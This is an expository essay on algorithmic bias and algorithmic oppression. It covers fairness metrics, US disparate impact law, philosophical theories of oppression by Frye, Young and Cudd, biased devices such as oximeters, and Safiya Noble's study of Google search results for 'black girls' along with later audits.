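# Algorithmic oppression: how machine learning harms marginalized groups, and what that asks of fairness research

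## Machine learning decisions about people and the start of fairness research

Algorithmic oppression is the idea that automated systems fail marginalized groups in ways that follow and strengthen existing social hierarchies. Safiya Umoja Noble introduced the term in a 2018 book on search engines. An older and much more common alternative is algorithmic bias, which means a systematic difference in how a system treats different groups or how well it works for them, whatever the cause.

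Both terms come from a debate about software that makes or guides decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, who waits for trial in jail and who gets a nurse's visit. Much of that software relies on machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from past records instead of following one written by a programmer. Research on the fairness of such systems grew into its own field in the 2010s and took much of its vocabulary from statistics and American discrimination law.

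### How a model learns to score people

Suppose a hospital runs a programme that gives patients extra care: a weekly call from a nurse, help with their medicines and quicker access to appointments. The programme has places for only some patients and the doctors have no time to read every file, so the hospital wants to use a score to identify the patients who need the extra care most.

The hospital's engineers start with the records of past patients, which are the training data. Each record contains features, which are facts the hospital knew at the time, such as age, diagnoses, prescriptions, emergency visits and perhaps a zip code. It also contains the target, the later outcome that the score should predict. The model is a formula that turns a patient's features into a number, using weights that set how much each feature counts. During training, the computer repeatedly predicts the outcome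 for each past patient, compares the prediction with the recorded outcome and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. If emergency visits predict the outcome better than age does, the weights come to reflect that without anyone specifying it. The hospital then uses the model to score current patients and offers the programme to everyone above a cut-off it chooses.

Someone also has to choose the target, which is harder than it looks. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, explained the difficulty to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination. An employer may want a model that finds "good" workers, but "good" has no self-evident meaning, so someone must turn it into a quantity that a computer can predict. Reasonable people will disagree about which quantity to use, and some choices will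 exclude more members of disadvantaged groups than others.

The hospital has the same problem, because no column in its records measures need. The engineers will probably settle for a proxy label, a measurable quantity that the model predicts in place of what its users care about. They could use next year's medical spending, since billing records cover every patient. But people who have trouble getting to a doctor cost little, however ill they are, so a model that predicts spending will rank them as healthy. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) opens its survey of the field with a real American tool that underestimated Black patients' needs in this way.

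### Counting the mistakes

Before using the score, the hospital tests it on 1,000 earlier patients whose records the engineers kept out of training. Doctors have read those records and noted who became seriously ill within a year. Here are invented counts for such a test.

| | Became seriously ill | Stayed well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the patient | 150 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 250 |
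| Model did not flag the patient | 50 (false negatives) | 700 (true negatives) | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the model flagged someone. A false positive is a patient whom it flagged and who stayed well; a false negative is an ill patient whom it missed. Carey and Wu list eight different rates that one can compute from the four counts, and three of those, together with the base rate, are enough to follow most of the debate:

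- The base rate is the share of all patients who became ill: 200 / 1,000, or 20%.
- The true positive rate is the share of ill patients whom the model flagged: 150 / 200, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of well patients whom the model flagged: 100 / 800, or 12.5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged patients who became ill: 150 / 250, or 60%.

The false positive rate is 12.5%, because the model flagged 100 of the 800 patients who stayed well. It is easy to confuse this with the share of flagged patients who stayed well, which is 40%, or 100 of 250. If the hospital lowers its cut-off, the model will catch more of the ill patients but also flag more of the well ones.

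Whether false negatives or false positives do the harm depends on what happens to people who are flagged. In the hospital, flagged patients get help, so the 50 false negatives are the people who lose out. When a court uses a score to decide who stays in jail before trial, people who are flagged can lose their freedom, so the false positives are the ones harmed.

Researchers look for algorithmic bias by making a table like this for each group and comparing the rates. The comparison is only as reliable as the outcome columns. If the hospital had sorted its patients by spending, an ill person who could not get to a doctor would be counted among the 700 true negatives, and the error would not show up in any of the rates.

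### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American law recognizes two forms of discrimination, and fairness researchers borrowed both. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. An employer commits it by throwing out applications from women, or by rejecting applicants from a certain zip code to keep out its Black residents. Disparate impact, as Prince and Schwarcz (2023) define it, involves a practice that is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms members of a protected class. It doesn't require intent to discriminate. A minimum height for a job, for example, excludes more women than men.

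Under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, a disparate impact case can go through three steps. First, the applicant shows that a practice harms one group more than others. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would discriminate less.

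Federal agencies judge the size of the gap by a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which appears in the employee selection guidelines of the EEOC (2024). If a screening test passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. Because that is below four fifths, the agencies will generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact, their name for disparate impact in hiring and promotion. If 50 women passed, they generally would not. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few applicants. Even when the gap is clear, the employer may keep the test after validating it, which means producing evidence that it predicts or measures something important to the job. In May 2023 the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how these requirements may apply to hiring tools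 that use AI.

The four-fifths figure is now used well beyond employment law, though Title VII does not govern a hospital's choice of patients. Carey and Wu note that fairness researchers who compare acceptance rates between groups often allow a slack of 0.2 to match the four-fifths rule. This use treats the figure as a pass mark, a stronger role than the guidelines gave it.

Deleting race and sex from the data seldom prevents discrimination, because other features carry much of the same information. In a segregated city, for example, a zip code is a fair guess at race. Features that stand in for group membership are called proxies, as distinct from proxy labels, which stand in for the target. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone describes the resulting paradox that a decision-maker must ignore the protected characteristic to avoid disparate treatment but consider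 it to avoid disparate impact.

Several US agencies have recently taken one side of that paradox. The Federal Trade Commission has abandoned discrimination cases based on disparate impact, reasoning that they exceed its authority and in effect require companies to decide by race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule may also be rescinded. Four agencies adopted them in 1978, and in June 2026 one of them, the Justice Department, concluded that the guidelines' approach to disparate impact is inconsistent with Title VII, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The EEOC projected a final decision to rescind the guidelines for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports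 that it has sent the rescission to the White House for review.

Rescission would change less than it seems to, because disparate impact is part of the statute itself, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring cases, but employers would lose the standard method for proving that a test is valid.

In law, a protected group is one defined by a characteristic such as race, sex or religion, and the protection covers every group so defined, whether or not it is disadvantaged in society. The four-fifths rule, for example, compares any race, sex or ethnic group with whichever group has the highest rate, so it covers men when a test favours women. A marginalized group, by contrast, is a social group with less power and fewer opportunities than others. Homeless people are a marginalized group, although Title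 VII does not list them, while men as such are not. Carey and Wu use "marginalized" where most fairness papers use "protected" or "sensitive", and their formulas give one value to the marginalized group and another to everyone else. On that view, it matters which group a gap disadvantages as well as how large the gap is.

### From bias in computer systems to a research field

Worries about computers and social hierarchy are older than machine learning. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science starts with Joseph Weizenbaum, who developed an early computer system for the Bank of America in the 1950s. Weizenbaum came to think that computerized banking let large institutions entrench their existing structures. In the 1970s and 1980s, the philosopher Langdon Winner argued that the people who develop a technology benefit the most from it, while those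 already at a disadvantage are harmed the most.

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into three kinds, according to its source. *Preexisting* bias comes from social institutions and practices. If a hospital's doctors have long dismissed some patients' pain, its records will understate how ill those patients were. *Technical* bias comes from technical constraints, as when a form has room for only one diagnosis per visit and people with several illnesses look healthier than they are. *Emergent* bias arises when a system is used. A score that works for city patients may fail in a rural hospital, where people go to the emergency room for different reasons. Only technical bias is a fault in the technology itself, so the scholarly idea of bias included much more than faulty code from early on.

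Twenty years later, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) brought the subject to discrimination law. They had already presented the core of the argument in their testimony to the EEOC, which went through the stages of building a hiring model and showed how an employer could discriminate by accident at each one. If an employer has always rejected graduates of women's colleges, the model is trained to imitate those rejections. If a company employs few older people, its records may include too few successful ones for the model to learn what they have in common. Features can also be too coarse. A university's reputation reveals little about a person's skills, and a model that relies on it will overlook able candidates from groups who seldom attend famous universities. Better information costs money, and employers may decide that the extra accuracy isn't worth it.

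Barocas and Selbst's most awkward case was Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would soon quit. Evolv found that one of the best predictors was the distance between a worker's home and workplace. It knew that residential segregation could tie distance closely to race, and it left the feature out. Other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how closely a feature must track group membership before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

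Such a model is also hard to challenge in court. A plaintiff can, in theory, attack an inaccurate model, because the employer has to show that it predicts something relevant to the job. A model that uses commuting distance may easily pass that test. It disadvantages people because it accurately reflects a real inequality in where they live. Barocas and Selbst concluded that best efforts against prejudice would not be enough, and that a solution would take "a wholesale reexamination of the meanings of 'discrimination' and 'fairness.'" They also saw a tension between two theories of the purpose of discrimination law. Under anticlassification, the law should stop decision-makers from sorting people by race or sex, while under antisubordination it should undo the arrangements that keep some groups beneath others.

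Also in 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that a widely used score that predicted whether defendants would reoffend was biased against racial minorities, and the subject reached the general public. By then, computer scientists were writing definitions of fairness that a program could check. A fairness metric is a formula that compares a model's decisions or errors across groups, for instance by comparing true positive rates for Black and white patients. A fairness method changes the data, the model or its decisions until the metric reaches the desired value. Engineers might give extra weight to the records of a group that is under-represented in the training data, or adjust the model's cut-off after training. Software packages such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 later made many of these techniques available to any programmer. Some of the metrics conflict, so a model generally cannot satisfy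 them all.

Nearly all of this work uses the term bias, which suggests an error that somebody could correct. Carey and Wu give the word two main meanings. In philosophy, it means prejudice for or against a person or group, usually unfair. In computer science, it means a skew in an algorithm's results caused by erroneous assumptions, normally in how people collected, sampled or measured the data. Commuting distance fits neither meaning very well, because an employer may have no ill will and correct data and still reject people whom segregation has kept far from good jobs.

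Some critics go further and object to the word "bias" itself. Birhane reports in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that they consider it abstract enough to make racism or ableism palatable, and think it presents the products of an oppressive system as accidents. The term still has some merit, because researchers can measure a gap between groups without first agreeing on what caused it. The dispute is over whether "bias" adequately describes what goes wrong when automated systems fail marginalized groups. If it does not, researchers can close every measured gap and still leave the harm in place, so they would need to find out how a method affects the people it is meant to protect before releasing it.

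## What oppression means, and how a thing can be oppressive

Scholars who speak of algorithmic oppression take their meaning of the word largely from feminist philosophers of the 1980s and 1990s, for whom oppression is a lasting social arrangement of barriers that holds back the members of a group. The word usually brings to mind a tyrant, such as Pharaoh ruling the Hebrews or the white government of South Africa under apartheid. That sense would seldom fit a scoring model, since the engineers who train one on medical bills generally want to help patients. Philosophers disagree on several points, including whether somebody must intend such barriers for them to be oppressive.

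### Frye's birdcage

In *Oppression*, the American philosopher Marilyn Frye (1983) worried that people were stretching the word to cover any suffering, including men's inability to cry. She thought people can be miserable without being oppressed. She went back to the root of the word, "press". Something pressed is caught between forces and barriers that together stop it from moving.

Frye's best-known image is a birdcage. If you look closely at one wire, you can't see why the bird doesn't fly around it, and you could inspect every wire in turn without finding the reason. You have to step back to see that the wires form a network, which confines the bird as firmly as a solid wall. Frye thought people overlook oppression because they examine one barrier at a time and find each trivial.

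The barriers often work through what Frye called a double bind, a situation with very few options, all of which carry a penalty. Her example is the demand that oppressed people smile and be cheerful. If they comply, they signal that they accept their situation, and nobody needs to notice them. If they don't, they look bitter or dangerous and can lose their jobs as a result.

Many barriers are not part of an oppressive structure. A rich man who breaks his leg skiing and waits for hours in a blizzard is in pain, and somebody's negligence may be to blame, but no structure is holding him back. The edge of a racial ghetto is a harder case because it limits people on both sides. It keeps Black residents in and, to some extent, white people out, which a white person may find frustrating. For Frye it still oppresses only the residents, since white people built the barrier and benefit from it. However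 loudly someone complains about a barrier, Frye judges whether it oppresses them by asking who builds and maintains it, whose interests it serves, whether it is part of a structure that confines some group, and whether the person belongs to that group.

The cage metaphor is too strong in one respect. In her lecture notes *Oppression* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2017), the philosopher Sally Haslanger warned that oppression need not block every option. In her view, what matters is that belonging to a group subjects people to structures that unjustly subordinate them, and that leaving is impossible or very hard. Sweatshop workers, for example, can quit, but they have no other reasonable way to support their families.

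### Young's five faces

Iris Marion Young's account of oppression, which appears in *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014) and in a 1990 book, is probably the one that writers on technology borrow most. She began with how American social movements had used the word since the 1960s, to mean the injustice that people suffer through the everyday practices of a well-intentioned society. Its causes lie in habits, stereotypes, market mechanisms and bureaucratic rules. The people who keep it going are mostly doing their jobs and don't think of themselves as oppressing anyone. So an oppressed group, she argued, need not have a matching group of oppressors, but there is always a group that is privileged in relation to it and so has an interest in keeping things as they are.

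Young also denied that one definition could fit every case. Her list of oppressed groups included women, Black Americans, Jews, gay men, old people, the working class and disabled people. All of them, she wrote, face some limit on their ability to develop and use their capacities and to express their needs, thoughts and feelings. Beyond that she found no common core, and she thought the search for one had mainly produced fruitless quarrels about whose oppression was worse. She offered five categories instead, any one of which is enough to make a group oppressed:

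- Exploitation is the steady transfer of the results of one group's work to another group. In much of the world's farming, women produce the goods and men take them to market and often keep all the income.
- Marginalization pushes people out of useful participation in social life, usually because the labour system cannot or will not use them. A worker laid off at 58 whom no employer will interview is in this position.
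- Powerlessness is the condition of those who must take orders and rarely have the right to give any. A hospital cleaner may answer to nurses, doctors and managers and have no say over even the cleaning schedule.
- Cultural imperialism makes a group's own point of view invisible while stereotyping the group as "the Other". Native Spanish speakers in the United States can find their language treated as a deviation from normal life.
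- Violence counts as oppression when it is a social practice aimed at members of a group because they are members. A gay man who has never been attacked may still avoid holding his partner's hand in the street.

*Iris Marion Young's Five Faces of Oppression* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2023) calls oppression a "cluster" concept and notes that a group may well face several of its five forms at once.

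Young thought that distributing goods more evenly would not end any form of oppression. She pointed out that a pensioner with enough money can still be marginal through uselessness, boredom and lack of self-respect. Redistributing the proceeds of exploitation does not change the process that transfers them, so the inequality comes back.

Young's account depends on a distinction between aggregates and social groups. An aggregate is any set of people who share an attribute, such as eye colour, the make of their car or the street they live on. A social group has a shared history and social status, and belonging to it is part of its members' identities. It exists only in relation to other groups, and outsiders sometimes create it. In Young's example, the authorities in Vichy France marked people as Jews who were so assimilated that they had no specifically Jewish identity, and those people then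 developed one. A column for race in a hospital's database therefore records an attribute but leaves out the history, status, identity and relations to other groups that define a social group. *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups* criticizes Young's own categories as arbitrary and inconsistent, and for attributing a fixed essence to certain groups.

### Stricter accounts and the disputed conditions

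In *Oppression by Choice*, Ann Cudd (1994) defined oppression more precisely, with four conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Oppression must involve physical or psychological harm, though the victims need not recognize it. The harm must come to people through their membership in a group identifiable independently of its oppression. Some other people must benefit, or think they do. Finally, there must be coercion or force.

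Cudd accepted Young's analysis of the kinds of harm but denied that any one of them was enough for oppression. She imagined a white, upper-middle-class college basketball player whose university profits from his games while the eligibility rules of the time keep him from sharing in the proceeds. The university exploits him, so on Young's account he would be oppressed, which Cudd found implausible. Young could fairly reply that exploitation, in her sense, is something one social group does to another, and that college athletes look more like an association, which people join, than a social group.

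Cudd's condition of coercion is the most distinctive. She included it to answer the philosopher Michael Levin, who had claimed that sex roles don't oppress women if they result from what women and men prefer. Cudd agreed that a truly voluntary choice would defeat the charge of oppression. But a choice can be sensible and still be coerced, as when a person hands a mugger her wallet. On the kind of theory Cudd defended, people are coerced when they lack an option that they morally ought to have, regardless of how they feel about it. Her later book, *Analyzing Oppression*, explains how societies arrange rewards so that unpaid work at home is the best option open to many women, even though it damages their economic future. By the same reasoning, a tenant's agreement to automated screening doesn't show that the screening is harmless if she agreed because every landlord in town requires it.

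Other philosophers do not make coercion a separate condition. Young explicitly distinguished oppression from coercion by a tyrannical power, and Haslanger's idea of costly exit falls somewhere between requiring coercion and leaving it out.

There is more agreement about intention. Cudd reserved the word "oppressor" for people who know the results of what they do, and she held that oppression often occurs without an oppressor. In her MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Haslanger distinguishes individual oppression, in which a person or a dominant group holds power over others and uses it unjustly, from structural oppression, in which power is spread through a system, as when a majority votes for what suits it and the minority suffers as a result. Frye's view is harder to classify. She warned against focusing on one man's motives, but she appealed to white people's intentions in the case of the ghetto.

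Most of these accounts require that some group gains from the oppression. Frye's definition, as quoted in Feminism in India's *Book Review* (2021), includes a group's "subordination to another group". Elanor Taylor's *Groups and Oppression* (2016) likewise describes oppression as an injustice in which one social group is subordinate while another is privileged. Cudd argued that many social rewards are zero-sum, so keeping Black workers out of some jobs leaves more of those jobs for white workers. A reviewer of *Analyzing Oppression* was not convinced that another group always gains. The reviewer argued that men might turn out to be worse off under male domination, given how much lethal violence they suffer because of ideas about manhood, and saw no reason why that would mean women had never been oppressed. That seems right, but dropping the condition creates a problem for Frye's test for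 telling the two sides of a barrier apart, which relies on who benefits.

Requiring that oppression involve a social group also causes problems. The same reviewer pointed out that short men earn less than tall men and seem less authoritative to others. On Cudd's definition, they may therefore count as oppressed, along with almost everybody else. Cudd can answer that harms differ in severity and reach. Taylor thinks theories of oppression face serious and mostly unrecognized problems about what a social group is, although she expects philosophers can solve them. Stoljar (2024), in *Oppression and Nonhuman Animals*, compares the standard conception of oppression, which depends on social groups, with an ideological one to see whether the idea could extend to animals.

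### How a soap dispenser can be racist

Frye and Young wrote about people and institutions, and it is not obvious that an object could oppress anyone. In a 2015 video called "Whites Only?", a hotel guest named T. J. Fitzpatrick showed an automatic soap dispenser that worked for his light-skinned friend but not for his own dark hand. The sensor emits infrared light and detects a hand by the light it reflects, and lighter skin reflects more. Fitzpatrick called the dispenser racist. Liao and Huebner's *Oppressive Things* argues that he was right and tries to explain how a thing with no beliefs can be racist.

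Liao and Huebner begin with a coin that lands on heads too often, which is biased only in the statistical sense. A slot machine's bias also has some social meaning, because it benefits the casino at the players' expense. Scissors made for right-handed people have a bias with more social meaning, because they belong to a world that treats right-handers as normal and everyone else as a special case. But Liao and Huebner don't call the scissors oppressive in the present-day United States, where they see little sign of oppression against left-handed people.

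The scissors lack congruence with an oppressive system. Congruence has three conditions. The object must be biased in the same direction as the rest of the system. The system must have helped make the object the way it is. The object must also guide how people think and what institutions do. A "mammy jar", a container in the form of a caricatured Black servant, met all three conditions in the segregated South. The same jar forgotten in an attic still expresses racism, but it no longer influences anyone, so in Liao and Huebner's sense it is not a racist thing. Congruence comes in degrees and depends on an object's surroundings, so nobody can establish it by examining the object alone.

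Kodak's Shirley cards are their fullest example. For many years photographers checked the colours of their prints against a reference photograph of a woman with ivory skin, brown hair and red lipstick, known as Shirley after the first model. They judged a print correct if Shirley looked right. Darker skin came out badly because the card made one complexion the standard for all skin.

Kodak could have developed film that was sensitive to a wider range of skin tones, although video engineers at the American broadcasters CBS and NBC told the researcher Lorna Roth that colour balance was purely a matter of physics. Kodak had little commercial reason to do so, because people of colour were not its intended customers. Their weaker buying power was itself a product of racial inequality, so that inequality helped shape the film. From the 1960s Kodak did study local tastes and issue different films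 and Shirley cards for different markets, which helped. Yet a single standard for "Asia Pacific, China, and Japan" would probably favour the richer market, Japan, over darker-skinned people in Southeast Asia and Polynesia.

To show how things influence people in turn, Liao and Huebner quote the writer Syreeta McFadden, who hated the way colour film showed brown skin, came to think that no photograph could capture her likeness and began to avoid group photos. They suggest that such pictures also affect who looks good on screen, then who gets cast, and finally which faces the makers of the next camera have in mind. They use the term "material anchors" for objects that stabilise people's habits of thought in this way. They argue that this would explain why the effects of training people out of unconscious prejudice fade within a day, because people go back to surroundings that haven't changed.

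This is the least supported part of the theory. McFadden's testimony is vivid, but it comes from one person, and Liao and Huebner ask readers to imagine part of the chain from film stock to casting. They have even less evidence for the soap dispenser. It plainly frustrates dark-skinned guests, but whether it changes what anyone believes or does needs to be tested by experiment.

### Medical devices and AI systems

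Medicine offers better evidence of influence in both directions. Liao and Carbonell's *Materialized Oppression in Medical Tools and Technologies* compares two devices. A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip to estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, and it tends to read too high on darker skin. Laboratory studies found the error in the 1980s, but its importance for patients became widely known only in 2020. That year, researchers compared thousands of readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. They found that oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. During the pandemic, doctors might tell patients at home to come to hospital if their reading fell below 92%. Hewlett-Packard had sold better technology in the 1960s and 1970s, an ear oximeter designed to work on a variety of skin tones, but the company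 later left the medical business.

A spirometer measures how much air a patient can blow out. Its makers first calibrated it on white people, and Black people's readings were lower on average. Samuel Cartwright, a physician who defended slavery, used the difference to argue that Black people needed forced labour to keep their blood healthy. Modern American spirometers came to "correct" for race by lowering the expected result by 10–15% for Black patients and 4–6% for Asian patients, so a sick Black patient could appear normal. Beliefs about race shaped the machine, and its readings made those beliefs look scientific. The correction then made them part of clinical practice, where some doctors did not know what reference values their machines used.

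The oximeter makes errors because its design ignores skin colour, while the spirometer makes errors because its design takes account of race. Liao and Carbonell see these as the same problem, since both designs use white bodies as the norm and both errors can leave Black patients without care. An engineer who looked only for a technical fault would see the errors as unrelated.

*AI, Normality, and Oppressive Things (Extended Abstract)* (Lin and Huang, 2025) extends the idea from physical objects to software. It argues that many AI systems are oppressive things because they present one group as normal, which they can do through content, performance or style. An image generator that drew nearly every doctor as a white man would do this through content, and a dictation program that worked well only for the majority's accent would do it through performance. Style, the subtlest of the three, includes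 an assistant's accent and way of communicating.

Lin and Huang draw on Frye's double bind to argue that a system can oppress a group even if it benefits that group. Suppose a writing tool turns a job applicant's dialect into standard business English. If she uses it, she may get the interview, but she also helps reinforce the idea that her way of speaking is unfit for work. If she refuses, she may not get the job. An evaluation based only on interviews would count the tool as a success. Lin and Huang add that the effect is more worrying when many organizations rely on the same or similar systems and when those systems seem neutral.

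### Three test cases

Suppose a soap dispenser works on dark hands but does not work on light ones. The gap between the groups could be as large as in Fitzpatrick's hotel, and a fairness metric that compared failure rates would give the same figure with the labels swapped. In the United States, though, the dispenser would not be congruent with the racial hierarchy, because its bias would disadvantage the dominant group. It would still be biased and badly made, and its light-skinned users would have every right to complain. Liao and Carbonell make a similar point about oximeters. A sensor could just as well have erred on light skin, but it is no accident that the error on dark skin went uncorrected for decades.

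It is harder to deny that a privileged group is oppressed when the harm to it is serious and comes from society itself. Hochan Kim compares the higher rate of maternal deaths among Black Americans with the higher rate of suicide among men, which research links partly to traditional masculinity. Social structures contribute to both, yet many people would call only the first oppressive. Frye would explain the difference by asking who benefits overall from the norms of masculinity. Her explanation may settle whether the word "oppressive" applies, but it is no reason to care less about the men's deaths.

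Some faults harm people with no history of subordination. Liao and Carbonell give the example of the ordinary electric chainsaw, which is more likely to injure left-handed users. Losing a finger is far worse than going without soap, but the saw is merely biased, because left-handed people as a group do not face barriers across the rest of their lives. So severity does not separate bias from oppression. The same saw would be oppressive in a society that punished left-handedness.

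This case also shows a gap in the theory, because congruence is good at identifying things that continue an old hierarchy but poor at identifying things that start a new one. If a hiring program used by every large employer kept rejecting people with some arbitrary trait, those people would at first be an aggregate, and the program could not be congruent with a system that did not yet exist. After ten years without work, they might well be a social group, much as official labels made one in Vichy France.

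Finally, imagine that a nurse picks up a discarded oximeter by mistake, uses it once on a Black patient, misses a dangerously low oxygen level and throws the device away. The bias has its usual direction and history, and the patient may die. But if nobody relies on the device again and the incident changes no one's habits or beliefs, the case resembles the jar in the attic, and calling it oppressive adds little to calling it a deadly mistake. The answer changes if the same model is in daily use on all the other wards, because the reading is then one wire among many. To find that out, an investigator would have to look beyond the device to how hospitals use it, on which patients, and what the staff do when a reading and a patient's appearance disagree.

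## The concept of algorithmic oppression and the case for using it

Safiya Umoja Noble, who introduced the term algorithmic oppression, studied a search engine in this wider way. She worked in marketing and advertising for more than 15 years before becoming a scholar of information, and she wanted to know both what is on a page of search results and who pays for it.

### What Noble searched for

In *Algorithms of Oppression*, Noble (2018) recounts that in 2009 a colleague, André Brock, told her she should see what happens when you google "black girls". The results stunned her, but she assumed they were an aberration. Two years later, her preteen stepdaughter and some cousins were visiting, and she searched the same words to find websites that might interest them. She again got a page filled with pornography, with the girls a few feet away. She had expected her search history, full of Black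 feminist texts, to have changed the results by then.

She had not typed "porn" or "sex", as she pointed out in Time. Her main evidence is a screenshot of the first page of results from 18 September 2011. According to *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, five of the top ten results sexualized Black girls and only three were blogs about the social or cultural life of Black women and girls. Another was for a British rock band of white men who called themselves Black Girls. The advertisements beside the results were also sexually explicit.

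Noble kept collecting searches until 2015. She recorded how Google completed phrases such as "why are black women so" and "why are white women so", and which pictures it returned for "beautiful", "ugly" and "professor style". The pictures for "professor style" didn't show professors who looked like her.

### Her explanation

Google's usual defence was that its results reflect what people post and search for online. A 2013 United Nations campaign against sexism made a similar assumption when its posters presented real Google suggestions, such as that women should "be slaves", as evidence of what the public thinks of women. Noble found the posters powerful but objected that the campaign blamed users and not the company that ranks the results.

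Her own explanation has three parts. The first is advertising. Google lets anyone buy space beside the results for particular words, including "black girls". In The Root's *Google Equates Black Girls With Sex; Why?*, Noble concluded that "identity is for sale to the highest bidder". The second is the ranking of unpaid results, which depends partly on clicks and links, and which website owners pay consultants to influence. Pornographers have plenty of money for this and a large audience, while Black girls have neither. In *Google Search*, Noble (2013) added that even if all Black girls searched for themselves, people looking for pornography would outnumber them. The third is Google's dominance of the search market, which leaves people who dislike how it represents them with few ways to make it change.

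This explanation does not require anyone at Google to despise Black girls, so it is close to Young's idea of oppression by people who are mostly doing their jobs. It explains the advertisements better than it explains the unpaid results. Noble acknowledged that Google used separate algorithms for the two, and she could not see how either worked.

LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, has a simpler explanation. She told The Markup (2020), a news organization that investigates technology companies, that Google had too little other content to find, and that pornographers had done a better job than anyone else of producing pages about "Black girls". Noble replied that there were all kinds of Black communities online and that search engines failed to pick them up. Shambo's point probably accounts for some of the pattern, but it implies that Google could not have done much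 better with the pages it had, and Google improved its results soon afterward.

### What Google changed

Noble wrote about her findings for *Bitch* magazine in spring 2012. On 15 April Noble (2012) added a note that Google had recently changed its algorithm and that pornography was no longer the main result for "Black girls". However, a Reuters report dates the change to after her 2013 journal article. The timing suggests that the publicity caused the change, but Google made no official statement at the time, so this is unproven. For a while the new top result was a site called "Black Girls Are Easy", which Noble described as not pornographic but full of old stereotypes. She wrote that results for Asian and Latina girls had not improved in the same way. By 2020 a search for "Black girls" led to non-profit groups such as Black Girls Code.

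That year reporters at The Markup found the old association in another Google product, Keyword Planner, which suggests search terms for advertisers to buy. When the reporters entered "Black girls", it returned 435 suggestions, of which Google's filter marked 203 as adult. Many of the rest were also pornographic. "Latina girls", "Asian girls" and the matching phrases for boys also led mostly to pornography, while "White girls" and "White boys" returned nothing. Google blocked all such combinations shortly after the reporters asked about them. It said that a filter had failed but did not explain why the phrases for white children returned nothing. A shortage of non-pornographic pages about Black girls wouldn't explain this, since pornography with white performers is common.

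Google later made a broader fix. In March 2022 the company told Reuters that it had cut explicit results for searches such as "latina teenager" by 30% over the past year (Dave, *Google cuts racy results by 30% for searches like 'Latina teenager'*). It had used BERT, a language model, to better judge whether a person wanted racy results or general ones.

### What later audits found

In the most systematic follow-up, *Foreign beauties want to meet you*, Urman and Makhortykh (2022) combined 242 names for national, ethnic, regional and religious groups with seven words such as "women", "men" and "girls" to make 1,694 queries. A program ran all of these on nine days in July and August 2020, through servers in Washington and Dublin.

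More than 80% of the advertisements appeared on searches about women, and over 90% led to dating or "mail-order bride" sites. Searches for Ukrainian, Russian and Asian women attracted the most advertisements, and even a search for "Ukrainian males" brought up offers to meet Ukrainian women. Advertisers were not just buying the most popular searches, because most of the queries with many advertisements were less popular than randomly chosen queries with none. These results are good support for Noble's claim that companies trade in the identities of some women more than others.

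The unpaid results are harder to interpret. Urman and Makhortykh measured how strongly each group's name was associated with words about sex, dating and looks. They used word embeddings, which place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. Most of the words they tested were closer to women than to men, although "erotic" and "porn" were closer to men. The associations varied with nationality rather than ethnicity, and "Black" had few of them. Google's results for "Black girls" no longer looked like those Noble had described, and Urman and Makhortykh took this as proof that the company could fix other searches too.

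Urman and Makhortykh concluded that Google sexualized women from poorer regions and Eastern Europe the most. Yet the two group names with the most sexualized associations in the Irish data were "Luxembourger" and "Dutch", and few people would place Luxembourgers near the bottom of any global hierarchy. The collection of text was small for this technique, so the ranking may be partly noise, but that would also make it weak evidence for the pattern they expected.

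Urman and Makhortykh also looked for a link between paid and unpaid results. In the American data, sites that advertised made up 2.9% of the unpaid links on searches with many advertisements and 2.3% on the others. The Irish shares were 0.06% and 0.05%, too close to count as a difference. This is only slight evidence that advertising money raises sites in the unpaid ranking, and they say that their method cannot identify causes.

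Image searches show related patterns. *Identifying Stereotypes in the Online Perception of Physical Attractiveness* (2016) compared the pictures that Google and Bing returned for beautiful and ugly women in up to 42 countries, and found negative stereotypes of Black women in the United States and several Hispanic countries. In the same year, people noticed that a search for "three black teenagers" returned an array of mug shots, while "three white teenagers" returned smiling young people with sports equipment. According to *Fairness in Image Search* (2023), Google answered that unpleasant portrayals online can affect image results. The problem extends beyond Google and companies that sell advertising. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that in September 2021 the search page for LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned images for training AI models, returned pornographic pictures for "Latina"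 and "Black-woman". Advertising on the search page can't be the direct cause there, but the pornography industry's success on the wider web may well be.

### How far her searches carry

*Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (2021) describes Noble's method as a qualitative analysis of selected queries. This analysis is enough to prove that a leading search engine returned pornography for an innocent query about Black girls, and did so for years. It can't show how common such results were across all searches about people, because Noble chose her main query after a colleague warned her about it. It also can't separate the effects of advertising, clicks, links and the supply of web pages.

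Noble acknowledged that search changes constantly and that her account of 2009 to 2015 would be history by the time anyone read it. When the book appeared, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers publicly criticized it because a search mentioned in the blurb no longer gave the results described. The institute's outreach historian, Alexander Magoun, later admitted that he hadn't read the book, and apologized.

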